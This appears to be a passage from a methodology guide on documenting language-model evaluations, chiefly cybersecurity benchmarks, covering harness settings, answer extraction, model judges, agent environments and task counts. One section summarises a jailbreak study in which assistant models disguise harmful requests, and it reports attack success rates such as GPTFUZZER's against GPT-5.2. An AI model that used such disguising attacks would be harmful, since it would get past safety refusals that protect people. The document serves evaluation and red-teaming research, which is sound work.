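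A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds up the numbers for each request, which can change how the results are rounded. Thinking Machines Lab, in research that Willison (2025) quotes, identifies this as the main reason why nearly all language model services are nondeterministic, since the batch size varies with the load. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on a different word.

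Evaluators who run open weights on their own hardware can prevent this with software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for the SGLang serving engine. The mode slows generation by 34.35% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. It also accepts a seed for each request, which makes runs above temperature 0 repeatable. Customers of an ordinary hosted service cannot control the batch, and a seed there fixes the random draws but not the probabilities they are drawn from.

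Agents can amplify a small difference, because a different command gives the model a different result to read at the next step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, using three models and two agent programs. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

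Two runs with similar totals can also differ in their individual results. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, GLM-5.3 found 127 confirmed vulnerabilities in the first run and 115 in the second, but only 82 were in both. Even a record that lists "temperature 0" therefore needs the number of runs and the results of each.

### SecEval: a token limit below the server's minimum

SecEval is a set of 2,189 multiple-choice questions, some with more than one correct letter. GPT-5.4 was the model that scored 0.3% on it without answering a question. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, this happened as follows:

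1. SecEval's script limited each answer to five tokens, which is enough for a few letters.
2. The Azure OpenAI service that hosted GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16. It rejected every request with HTTP status code 400 and a message that named the faulty parameter and the minimum.
3. The harness stored the error messages as answers, and letters in them happened to match the correct answer to six or seven questions.

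When the team raised the limit to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. If the team had logged HTTP status codes, it would have seen the problem at once, because all 2,189 requests had failed.

The script worked with servers that accepted short token limits, so testing it on a local model would not have revealed the fault. The team kept the five-token limit for those servers. A table that lists GPT-5.4's corrected score beside the others therefore needs a note about the different limit, whether or not the correction counts as a patch.

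### RedSage-Bench: a stop sequence inside the reasoning

RedSage-Bench has 30,000 multiple-choice questions in five tasks. Its released configuration ends each answer at the first line break, which suits a model that puts its answer on one line. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the server stopped at a line break near the start of that reasoning. Because the server returned an empty answer, Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on all five tasks.

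Berriche and colleagues then let the model finish, removed the reasoning from the output and applied the extractor to the rest. The average score rose to 85.9%, with individual tasks between 81.4% and 90.1%. One example in the audit presents the stop sequence as the only difference between the two runs, but the detailed list of settings shows that the team also raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048. The 85.9-point gain is therefore the combined effect of the two changes. With the original limit, some outputs might still have been cut off before the answer.

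The fields to log here are the finish reason and the number of output tokens. The finish reason may not be enough by itself, because in OpenAI's Chat Completions format it is "stop" both when the model ends its answer naturally and when a stop sequence cuts the answer off. If a model that normally reasons at length produces only a few tokens on every question, its answers are almost certainly unfinished. Some servers also return the string that triggered the stop, which shows whether a stop sequence cut the answer off.

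### CyberMetric: one benchmark, two decoding settings

The CyberMetric paper gives a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50. The released script sends none of these settings, so the server's defaults apply and decoding can differ between servers. Berriche and colleagues treated the script's decoding as greedy in their setup and compared it with the paper's sampling settings on the same 500 questions.

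Primus-Merged, a small model specialised for cybersecurity, answered 86 questions correctly (17.2%) with greedy decoding and 286 (57.2%) with sampling. Its answers to 274 questions changed between right and wrong, so 237 must have become right and 37 wrong.

The prompt ends with an instruction to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Under greedy decoding, Primus-Merged often continued the instruction by explaining what X meant instead of choosing a letter. Sampling made the model more likely to start an actual answer but did not give it more knowledge of security. When the team standardised the prompt and the other settings together, no model scored below 85.2%, so both of Primus-Merged's earlier scores mostly reflected whether it followed the format.

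The effect was also unusual. Primus-Nemotron, a related model, gained 11.4 points from sampling, but the other eight models' scores changed by three points or less. The 57.2% score comes from one sampled run with a fixed seed, and the team did not measure how much repeated runs would vary.

A log of the decoding parameters in each request would have exposed the mismatch if it marked missing values as "not sent". A harness that copies the temperature from the paper into its log would hide the mismatch.

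### Agent loops, tools and limits

When a model works as an agent, the harness controls much more of the model's input. It supplies the initial instructions, runs the model's commands, limits how much of the output is returned and ends the task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports with SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. One report used the official agent loop and the other a custom one. The maintainers had also moved the official loop's version tag in the meantime, so the researchers could not easily tell which version the first report had used.

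Epoch AI reports that a change of agent software alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on the same benchmark. An agent's record therefore needs these fields as well as the request parameters:

- the name and commit hash of the agent loop;
- every tool, with its version and the description that the model received;
- the limits on steps, tokens, time and cost, and the limit that ended each unfinished task;
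- the network access: none, a list of permitted addresses, or the open internet;
- the environment image, and the processor and memory limits.

The record should include a count of calls to each tool, with errors counted separately, because a list of available tools doesn't show which ones the agent used. In one arm of the vulnerability study, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave agents a tool for querying a graph of the code. GPT-5.5 used it in every batch of files where it was available. Gemma-4-31B used it in only three of 32 batches in each run, and some of its calls were malformed. For Composer-2.5, the agent software's log contained no identifiable calls, so the researchers could not establish whether the model had used the tool. A poor result from the "graph tool" setting is weak evidence about the tool if the model rarely used it.

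Network access affects what the test measures. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may find the original dataset or a site that has copied the problem. On a capture-the-flag task, it might find a published solution. Evaluators can block known sites, but they have to keep updating the blocklist, so the record should include the version they used.

### Environment images and resource limits

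Agents often work inside a container, an isolated environment that starts from a stored image with an operating system, programs and task files. People usually refer to an image by a tag such as `latest`, but a tag, like a model alias, can later point to something else. A digest is a hash of the image's contents, so a different image has a different digest. None of the eight agent benchmark papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited gave a digest. A file of build instructions is not a full substitute, because two people who follow it on different days can end up with different images.

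A digest fixes only what is inside the image. If the agent or the task installs software during the run, the result can change when someone updates that software. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) lists drift in external dependencies among the defects that agent benchmarks accumulate after release. Evaluators can prevent this by putting the dependencies in the image or installing fixed versions from a local copy.

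Two evaluators with the same image can still give the agent different amounts of computing power. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), infrastructure configuration can change agentic coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents that work through a command line, Anthropic found that scores differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the least resources (p < 0.01).

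How a harness enforces a limit matters as much as the number. According to ZenML's summary of Anthropic's work, Anthropic's evaluation framework treated each task's resource figures as both a guaranteed amount and a hard maximum. With no room above the guaranteed amount, a brief peak in memory use can kill a program, and the agent may then fail even though its approach was sound. The record should give the guaranteed amount and the maximum separately.

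Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with generous resources and then chose limits that would not affect the final score. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the token limit.

These measurements come from coding and command-line tasks, so the 6-point figure may not apply to security benchmarks. Security agents that compile large programs, crack passwords or run fuzzers (programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs) may be more sensitive to such limits.

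### A test of prompts and code context in vulnerability discovery

The October 2026 study by Galea Curmi and Wilde is a rare attempt to measure how much the harness contributes to a security task. The agents searched 150 files fixed at one commit, whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time. A simple scan first selected suspicious files. An agent then investigated them, and the same model rechecked its findings in a separate session. Whether a new finding counted depended on independent review and a working proof of concept.

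For four models, the researchers changed only what the agent received during the investigation. The minimal prompt, A0, asked the agent to review the code for security vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt, A1, added a role, a severity scale, a table of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false positives. The main experimental condition combined A1 with a map of function calls and data flows that the researchers produced with the code analysis tool CodeQL. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs.

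| Model | A0 | A1 | A1 with CodeQL context | Change from A0 to CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 0% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | +20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | +38% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | +96% |

The study's main finding is that the weaker the model, the more it gained between A0 and the CodeQL condition. But the researchers point out that this comparison changes both the prompt and the context. The engineered prompt alone helped all four models. Adding the CodeQL map to it helped only Gemma, and GLM-5.1 found 29.5 fewer vulnerabilities with the map than without it. The results support a claim about the prompt and map combined more than a claim that code maps help weaker models.

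The individual runs weaken the pattern further. With the CodeQL package, GLM-5.1 found seven fewer vulnerabilities than with A0 in the first run and 30 more in the second. GPT-5.5 found ten fewer and then ten more. The gains for Composer and Gemma appeared in both runs. The researchers advise reading the numbers as approximate effect sizes.

In another test, on 21 files from C and C++ projects with known vulnerabilities, every model found one or two more of the targets with the package than with the base harness. It is encouraging that every model improved, but gains of one or two in 21 are too small to establish the size of the effect.

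The record of such a run would be incomplete if it contained only "with a call graph". The team built a similar map with another tool, Trailmark, and compared the facts that each map gave the agents. The two maps shared 214 of 768 facts (27.9%). To know what the model saw, a reader would need the tool, its version and preferably the generated text.

In the larger comparison of 24 configurations, the models ran in agent programs with different tools and reasoning controls, a weakness the researchers also acknowledge. The GPT models ran in Codex, the Claude models in Anthropic's agent software, Composer and Grok in Cursor, GLM-5.3-Flash in OpenCode, and the others in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5's average of 86.5 vulnerabilities therefore applies to GPT-5.5 in Codex at "xhigh" effort, and part of its lead over GLM-5.1 in mini-SWE-agent may come from the software.

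Spending also differed, even for the same model in the same agent software. GLM-5.1 cost an average of $70.80 per run with A1 and $24.10 with the CodeQL package, while GPT-5.5 cost about the same with both. GLM-5.1 may have found more vulnerabilities with A1 partly because it did more work. Token and step counts for each run would help readers judge how much of the 29.5-vulnerability gap came from the extra work.

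## Naming the scored field: what was read from the output and how it became a number

After the model responds, the harness marks the response. A response can contain reasoning, a final answer, tool calls and files, and an agent may also have changed the system it worked on. Most scorers read only one of these. The scored field is the part that the scorer reads, together with the metric that the evaluator reports from it. If the answer is free text, the scorer also needs an extractor, which is a rule or program that finds the answer and converts it into a form the scorer can mark.

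"Accuracy" is too short an entry for the record. For a multiple-choice test, a usable entry is "first letter from A to D in the final answer, after removing the reasoning; one point if it matches the key; points as a percentage of all questions; higher is better".

### Low scores from the wrong part of the response

A scorer that reads the wrong part of a response usually produces a low score rather than an error, so the fault looks like a weak model. A score of 0.0% or 0.3%, as in the RedSage-Bench and SecEval runs, makes people suspicious, but other faults produce more believable scores.

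One task in the SECURE benchmark has 1,072 multiple-choice questions about attackers' techniques. SECURE's creators released no extractor, so Berriche and colleagues wrote one that took the first option letter in the response. On 950 of the questions, the model Primus-Merged explained the subject or repeated the list of options instead of just choosing one. Where it repeated the list, the extractor took the "A" at the top, whatever answer the model went on to give. Primus-Merged scored 11.4% with this extractor, and 78.5% after the team standardised the settings and replaced the extractor with a second model that read the whole answer. Some of that gain may come from the new settings, since Primus-Merged generated new responses.

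AthenaBench, a threat intelligence benchmark, has a task in which the model lists the attack techniques described in a text. The extractor reads only the last line, so a model gets no credit for correct techniques that it names in its reasoning but leaves off that line. AthenaBench tested three prompt styles with the same extractor: no examples, four examples, and a request for step-by-step reasoning. A model's score varied by up to 40 points between styles, with a median of 7. Each style produced new responses, so the models may also have answered better with some prompts than with others.

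Searching the whole response for the correct answer can give a model credit for an answer it abandoned. On one CTI-Bench question, Llama-3.3 first described the flaw as CWE-79, the correct code for that type of weakness, but then went back and forth between other codes and never settled on one. An extractor that searched for the correct code anywhere in the response would have given it a point.

The scored field can also be empty. On CyberMetric, Foundation-Sec, another security model, returned nothing for 490 of 500 questions and scored 1.0%. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder "ANSWER: X" from the prompt on 404 questions and scored 4.0%. In both cases, the extractor silently turned the response into "None", which the scorer marked wrong against the correct letter. With a clearer prompt and standardised settings, Foundation-Sec scored 85.2% and Gemma-4 scored 95.2%.

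An evaluator can catch most of these faults by storing the extracted answer next to the raw response and counting how often each value occurs. Hundreds of empty values would have exposed the CyberMetric problem, and a surplus of A's would probably have exposed the one in SECURE.

### Different extractors on the same output

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) describes how severe a security flaw is. An analyst or a model writes a vector, a line of eight codes separated by slashes. For example, AV:N means an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, PR:N means they need no privileges, and C:H means the damage to confidentiality is high. Two similar codes cover integrity and availability. A published formula turns the vector into a base score between 0 and 10.

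CTI-Bench has 1,000 questions that ask for such a vector. The prompt tells the model to put it on the last line, but the released extractor takes the last vector anywhere in the response. AthenaBench has a similar task, but its extractor reads only the final line. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same stored CTI-Bench responses from 10 models. At least one rule found a vector in 7,142 of the 10,000 responses, and the two rules gave different results for 30.4% of those.

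Nearly all of the disagreement came from models that kept writing after they had answered. The rules differed on 0.1% of responses or fewer for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 60.6% for GPT-OSS and 96.5% for Primus-Merged. In one example, Primus-Merged gave the correct vector and then filled the rest of its 32-line response with unrelated text about a course unit. An evaluator who tested the extractor only on the two commercial models would have had no reason to think the choice of rule mattered.

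The team found that none of the eight benchmarks includes following the format in the skill it tests, which favours the lenient rule. But someone who plans to connect the model to software that reads only the last line has good reason to prefer the strict rule.

RedSage-Bench's released code computes three metrics on the same responses, and its creators do not say which is the main one. Exact match requires the whole response to equal the correct answer, prefix match requires only the beginning to match, and the third metric uses a text pattern to find the chosen letter. The table gives the scores of six of the 10 models, in per cent.

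| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged often wrote the correct letter first and then explained it, so those answers passed under prefix match but failed under exact match. RedSage-Qwen3, a model from the benchmark's creators, ranks seventh of the 10 models by exact match and joint fourth by prefix match. The top two models also swap places, although the gaps between them are below one point.

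The most misleading figure is the 25.5% for GPT-OSS, which averaged 84.7% across the five tasks under the standardised settings. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the lower figure suggests a model with no security knowledge.

### Log-probabilities and generated answers

An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question without extracting an answer from generated text. The harness sends the question, looks up the log-probability of each option letter as the next token, and takes the most likely letter as the answer. The model can't lose points for bad formatting this way, but it also can't reason before it answers, and real users don't choose answers by comparing log-probabilities.

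On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the team extracted the letter from its generated answers and 86.6% by log-probability. Qwen3.6 scored higher with generated answers (85.9%) than by log-probability (59.2%), possibly because it normally reasons before it answers. But on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, Qwen3.6 scored 57.0% with generated answers and 80.0% by log-probability, so a reader can't convert one kind of score into the other by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The other six open models' scores on RedSage-Bench differed between the two methods by 0.3 to 5.2 points.

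The method also limits which models an evaluator can compare. The APIs the team used for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 did not return the necessary log-probabilities, so those two models have only generated scores. A table covering both commercial and open models may therefore mix the two methods, and each row needs a label naming the method used.

### Aliases, related answers and partial credit

In an attribution task, the model reads a description of an attack and names the group responsible. Security companies often give the same group different names. For example, APT28 and Fancy Bear are the same group, and a scorer that accepts only one of these names will mark the other wrong.

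CTI-Bench's released scorer has a strict mode and a lenient mode. The lenient mode goes beyond aliases and also gives credit for a different group if a list of connections marks it as related to the correct one. On one question, Llama-3.3 answered "Transparent Tribe" when the reference answer was "SideCopy". Only the lenient mode accepted this. Over all 50 questions, Llama-3.3 got 22 right (44%) in strict mode and 35 (70%) in lenient mode. The largest difference was 30 points, for Qwen3.6 (32% to 62%). The benchmark's documentation describes only exact matching, so a reader would not expect the lenient figure.

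AthenaBench scores its attribution task only under a strict rule, and Llama-3.3 scored 0% on it. The model scored 70 points higher on CTI-Bench under a lenient rule, and Berriche and colleagues attribute this gap to the different rules. The rules can explain only part of the gap, because the model still scored 44% on CTI-Bench under the strict rule, and the two benchmarks use different questions.

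An alias list can also change as analysts learn more and merge two groups or split one. The record should therefore include the version of the list and state separately whether related groups earn credit.

Questions with several correct options raise the issue of partial credit. SecEval requires the exact set of letters, so a model that answers "D" when the key is "AD" gets nothing. AthenaBench scores one of its tasks, on choosing mitigations, with a measure called F1:

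F1 = 2 × (correct items chosen) / (items chosen + items in the key)

By this measure, "D" would earn 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. A model that picked all four letters would earn 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), which is also 0.67, so partial credit can reward a model for choosing everything. The choice of scoring rule matters on SecEval because 927 of its 2,189 questions have more than one correct letter. The eight models with readable answers gave a single letter on between 10.1% and 33.0% of those questions. Some questions are worded as if only one answer is correct, so single-letter answers don't necessarily reflect missing knowledge.

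### Direction and scale

For its CVSS task, CTI-Bench reports the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average distance between the base score of the model's vector and that of the reference:

MAD = (1/n) × Σ |predicted scoreᵢ − reference scoreᵢ|

A lower MAD is better. On one question the reference vector has a base score of 9.8, while most models gave a vector that affects only availability and has a base score of 7.5. Their deviation on that question is 2.3. (The audit's automated check of the reference answers sided with the models here, so the record should also identify the version of the answer key.)

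Because MAD compares base scores, it can miss errors in the vectors. A vector with high damage to confidentiality alone also scores 7.5 if the other codes are the same. A model that labeled a crash as a data leak could therefore have a deviation of zero.

AthenaBench converts MAD to a percentage, where higher is better:

Score = max(0, 1 − MAD/7.7) × 100

GPT-5.4 had a MAD of 0.98 on CTI-Bench. On AthenaBench's scale, that would be (1 − 0.98/7.7) × 100, or 87.3%. The divisor of 7.7 is in AthenaBench's configuration file but not in its paper. Someone who guessed 10, the width of the CVSS scale, would get 90.2% from the same answers.

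Without the formula, a reader could easily take 87.3% for the share of correct vectors. The percentage also makes models look more alike. The 10 models' MADs on CTI-Bench ranged from 0.80 to 1.67, which AthenaBench's formula would convert to 89.6% and 78.3%. The weakest model's average error is about twice the strongest model's, but its score would be only about 11 points lower.

A lower MAD is better, so sorting a column of MADs from high to low puts the worst model first. To prevent this, the results format by Batzner and colleagues has a separate entry for each metric, with fields for its direction, type and range. Their example is a score of 0.31, which is good on a measure of toxicity but poor as the pass rate on a coding test.

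Berriche and colleagues report that models shift by up to five places between the CVSS tasks of CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, and they attribute this to the mismatch in the scores' direction and scale. The mismatch cannot be the whole cause, because converting MAD to a percentage preserves the models' ranking unless several fall to zero. In the team's scores, RedSage-Qwen3 is third on CTI-Bench and eighth on AthenaBench even when both lists are ranked from best to worst. Differences in the questions, the extractors and the treatment of unreadable answers probably account for much of the change.

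### Models as judges

When a text pattern isn't reliable enough to mark the answers, evaluators often use another language model as a judge. The score then depends on both models, so the record needs to include the judge's identifier, endpoint, prompt and parameters, as it does for the model under test.

The judge can also change or disappear. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, point out that companies can update closed models without notice or withdraw them, after which nobody can repeat the marking. OpenAI, for example, is retiring GPT-4o, which several chat benchmarks have used as a judge. The JudgeArena software therefore saves the judge's prompt, its settings and the software versions with every run. When a judge compares two answers, it also saves whether the run tried both orders, since a judge may favour an answer because of its position.

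In the Qatar audit, the judge was GPT-5.4 at temperature 0. Each call gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's response. The judge first had to copy out the answer the model had stated, without correcting it or inferring it from the reasoning, and then mark it correct or incorrect. Because the team stored both the copied answer and the verdict, anyone who disputes a mark can check whether the judge misread the response or misjudged the answer.

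The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the 10 models under test, so it might have favoured its own answers. To check, the team had Sonnet 4.6 mark the stored responses of every model except itself. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher when it marked itself than when Sonnet 4.6 marked it. This comparison left out CTI-Bench's attribution task, where disputes about aliases make the marking harder.

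Raw agreement can be flattering when most answers are easy to mark. If two judges each marked 90% of answers correct at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. In the audit, kappa was 0.99 overall but 0.83 on CyberMetric, so the record should give agreement for each task as well as overall.

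Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake, and only an independent check can reveal this. People checked 80 randomly chosen verdicts from the audit and agreed with all of them. The judge was right on 113 (94.2%) of 120 cases chosen for their difficulty.

These results apply to questions with a fixed reference answer. Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges on open-ended chat, where the judge predicts which of two answers a person preferred, and no judge in their English test had a kappa above 0.17. Much of that gap arises because people also disagree with each other about chat answers. Still, an evaluator who has a model mark free-form vulnerability reports can't rely on the audit's 99.6% and needs to measure agreement on those reports.

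### Attack success rate and the choice of judge

Because a judge decides which attacks succeeded, an attack success rate depends directly on what the judge reads and what it regards as success. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and test of jailbreaks, ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models and marked the responses with three judges:

- GPT-4.1-mini, which saw only the response;
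- a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, which saw the response and a description of the harmful behaviour;
- a simple rule that checked whether the response began with a refusal.

The refusal rule can count a harmless answer as a successful attack because the answer doesn't begin with a refusal. The rule can also miss a harmful answer that opens with a warning.

To show how much the judge's input matters, the team used an attack called ABJAttack, in which an assistant model rewrites each harmful request in a disguised form. Each of four assistants rewrote the same 100 requests to attack Qwen3-8B. The team then ran the HarmBench classifier on the saved responses twice, once with the original request and once with the full attack prompt. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

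| Assistant that wrote the attack | GPT-4.1-mini, response only | HarmBench, original request | HarmBench, attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3 | 6.2 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0 | 10.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0 | 3.0 | 83.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 61.0 | 18.0 | 89.0 |

Each row describes one set of responses, but the measured success rate of GPT-5.2's attacks is about 6% or 93% depending on what the same classifier was given. Vicuna-13B also ranks as the most effective assistant in two columns but third in the last one. Hong and colleagues suggest that the classifier may miss harmful content when it is given only the original request, because the response answers the disguised version. When it is given the attack prompt, it may label the response harmful because of harmful content in the prompt.

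The main results use the response-only judge, but none of the judges has yet been compared with human labels, so it is unclear which judge's scores are closest to the truth. The entry "Judged by HarmBench" is therefore incomplete unless it also identifies which text the classifier received as the description of the behaviour.

Changing the judge can reverse a conclusion about a defence. RPO, one of the nine defences, adds a tuned safety instruction to the prompt. With RPO, the attack success rate rose by 3.2 points under the response-only judge, fell by 2.0 points under the refusal rule, and showed no clear change under HarmBench.

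An attack success rate can also be low for reasons other than safety. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but to an average of only 24.8% after an attack had rewritten them. In many cases, the model failed to understand the disguised request. The record should therefore include the rate without an attack. For defences, it should also include performance on harmless tasks. A filter on the commercial models' outputs reduced the attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but also reduced their accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 60.6 points.

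A report that gives an average over several attacks should also give the result for each one. GPT-5.2's average attack success rate over 16 attacks was 4.7%, but one of them, GPTFUZZER, succeeded 41.8% of the time. An attacker can choose the best method, so the higher figure is more relevant to someone defending a system. Neither figure estimates the success rate on harmful requests in general, because the team chose 50 requests that were easy to get answered and 50 that were hard.

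### Flags, crashes and reports

An agent's final message is often a poor field to score, because the agent may claim to have broken into a system when it hasn't. Security benchmarks can instead check for evidence that the attack worked.

| Scored field | What a success shows | What it can miss or get wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured flag | The agent obtained the secret string | How the agent got it; progress that stopped short of the flag | Where the harness looks for the flag, and how many guesses it allows |
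| Reproduced crash | The agent's input makes the program fail | Whether the failure is the intended flaw; flaws that cause no crash | Program version, crash log, time limit and number of repeats |
| Judged report | A reviewer accepted the description of a flaw | Errors by the reviewer; duplicate reports of one flaw | The reviewer, the instructions and the evidence the reviewer saw |

A flag is the easiest output to score, since the harness only has to compare two strings. But the harness may look for the flag in a submission form, in the final answer or anywhere in the log. If it searches the whole log, an agent can earn the point when a command prints the flag, even if the agent never notices it. A correct flag also doesn't prove that the agent used the intended attack, because it may have found the string online or in a file someone left behind by accident.

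Flags usually give no partial credit. In AISI's 32-step cyber range, if the score counts only complete attacks, an agent that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that fails at the first. An evaluator could report the average number of completed steps instead, but that would be a different scored field and should go in a separate column.

To check a crash, the harness runs the target program on the agent's input. A crash shows that the input triggers some fault, though not necessarily the one in the task. If a repaired version of the program exists, the harness can run the same input on it too. An input that crashes both versions probably triggers a different bug. Some crashes happen only occasionally, so whether the agent passes can depend on how many times the harness runs the input.

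Some serious flaws cause no crash, such as a missing permission check that lets one customer read another's data. A benchmark may need written reports to cover these, and someone has to decide which reports are true. The score can depend on whether it counts all reports or only confirmed ones. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, for example, reviewers did not confirm roughly one in four reports from the older version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a count of all reports would include those in its score.

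For all three, the log of the agent's actions is the best evidence of how it got its result. The format by Batzner and colleagues can store an agent's messages and tool calls beside each task's score. With that log, a reader can check whether the agent exploited the target or opened a file that contained the flag.

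## Counting the tasks: smoke test, subset run, interrupted run or completed benchmark

The harness calculates the score by adding up the marks for each task and dividing by a number of tasks. Eighteen solved tasks give a score of 60% if that number is 30 but 45% if it is 40, so the record has to state the number and explain where it came from. The record also has to show whether the evaluator meant to run the whole benchmark and whether the harness finished it.

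A program can sort runs into four kinds if it has the evaluator's plan, saved before the run, and the task counts, saved after it. It applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

1. If the plan gives the purpose as testing the harness, the run is a smoke test.
2. If any selected task never started, or ended in an infrastructure failure that no retry fixed, the run is an interrupted run.
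3. If the evaluator selected fewer tasks than the named version of the benchmark contains, the run is a subset run.
4. Otherwise, the run is a completed run.

The run's purpose comes first because readers cannot infer it from the task counts. Ten tasks run to test the software look the same in the log as ten tasks run to measure the model, and a smoke test could cover all 100 questions of a small benchmark like MMLU-CS. A dated plan also stops an evaluator from relabeling a smoke test as a measurement because the result was good.

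The second rule is so strict that one lost request among the 30,000 questions of RedSage-Bench would make the run "interrupted", although it could change the score by only 0.003 points. An evaluator could set a tolerance instead, but readers would then have to know it to understand "completed". It is simpler to keep the strict label and publish the number of lost tasks beside it.

### Counts that add up

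| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| In the named version | Every task in the benchmark version that the record names |
| Released | Tasks in the public files |
| Selected | Tasks that the evaluator planned to run |
| Started | Selected tasks for which the harness sent at least one request |
| Infrastructure failures | Started tasks lost to the network, server, container or harness after all retries, including any still running when the run stopped |
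| Blocked | Started tasks that a provider's filter stopped |
| Finished | Started tasks on which the model's attempt ended normally or reached a stated limit |
| Unreadable | Finished tasks without an answer that the extractor could read |
| Judge failures | Finished tasks that the judge or scoring program failed to mark |
| Marked | Finished tasks with a readable answer and a mark |
| Scored | Tasks in the denominator of the published score |

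Three sums tie these counts together:

selected = started + never started

started = finished + infrastructure failures + blocked

finished = marked + unreadable + judge failures

The number of scored tasks depends on the denominator policy. If the evaluator leaves out unreadable answers, scored = marked. If it counts them as wrong, scored = marked + unreadable, and if it also counts blocked tasks as wrong, scored = marked + unreadable + blocked. A program can reject any record whose counts don't satisfy the equation for its policy.

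For GPT-5.4's faulty run on SecEval, correct entries would have been 2,189 tasks started and none finished.

### Benchmark sizes and declared subsets

The number of tasks reported in a benchmark's paper often differs from the number in its public files, and an evaluator may have good reasons to run only some of the public tasks. Berriche and colleagues published all three counts (reported, public and run) for each of their eight benchmarks.

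| Benchmark | Reported | Released | Scored | Reason for the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| SecEval | 2,126 | 2,189 | 2,189 | The documentation's total disagrees with its own counts by topic |
| SECURE | 4,068 | 4,068 | 2,502 | The audit used three of the six tasks |
| CTI-Bench | 4,947 | 5,610 | 4,610 | The audit left out a separate set of 1,000 questions |
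| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 8,100 | 8,100 | None |
| CyberMetric | 10,000 | 10,180 | 500 | The audit used a smaller set that the creators describe as human-validated |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,240 | 30,290 | 30,000 | The audit left out 240 open-ended and 50 validation questions |
| SecBench | 47,910 | 3,000 | 661 | The creators released only part, and most of that is not in English |

Some of the differences are mistakes in counting. CTI-Bench's paper gives no overall total, so the 4,947 is the sum of its figures for each task. For one task, the paper gives the number of distinct attack techniques (397) instead of the number of questions (60). With 60 in place of 397, the sum is 4,610, which is the number that the audit scored. A reader who trusted the 4,947 would have concluded that 337 questions were missing.

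SecBench's public release has 3,000 questions, of which 2,730 are multiple-choice and 270 ask for short answers. Only 661 of the public questions are in English, all of them multiple-choice. The audit's SecBench scores cover only those 661, or 1.4% of the benchmark that the paper describes. The creators have not released 44,910 of the benchmark's questions, so outsiders cannot run them. An accurate label for the audit's scores would be "the English multiple-choice questions in SecBench's public release".

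CyberMetric's 500-question subset is about 5% of the full set, but it is easy to defend because the benchmark's creators chose the questions and published them separately. Anyone can run the same questions, and an evaluator can't pick them to suit a model. The score applies only to those 500, though, because people have checked them, and they may be clearer, and perhaps easier, than the other 9,500 or so.

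Evaluators who choose their own subset should state:

- the list of task identifiers, or a hash of the list;
- the rule that produced the list;
- whether they chose it before or after they saw any results.

The number of tasks doesn't identify which tasks were run, because "500 questions from RedSage-Bench" could describe many different sets. If the evaluator sorts the task identifiers and hashes the sorted list, someone else can confirm that they have the same tasks. Nobody can recover the list from the hash, so the evaluator has to keep the list as well.

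The rule for selecting tasks determines which claims the score can support. A random draw with a recorded seed gives a fair estimate of the score on the whole benchmark. The first 50 tasks in the file may all concern one topic, so their score may not represent the whole benchmark. A subset selected by language or difficulty supports claims only about that language or difficulty.

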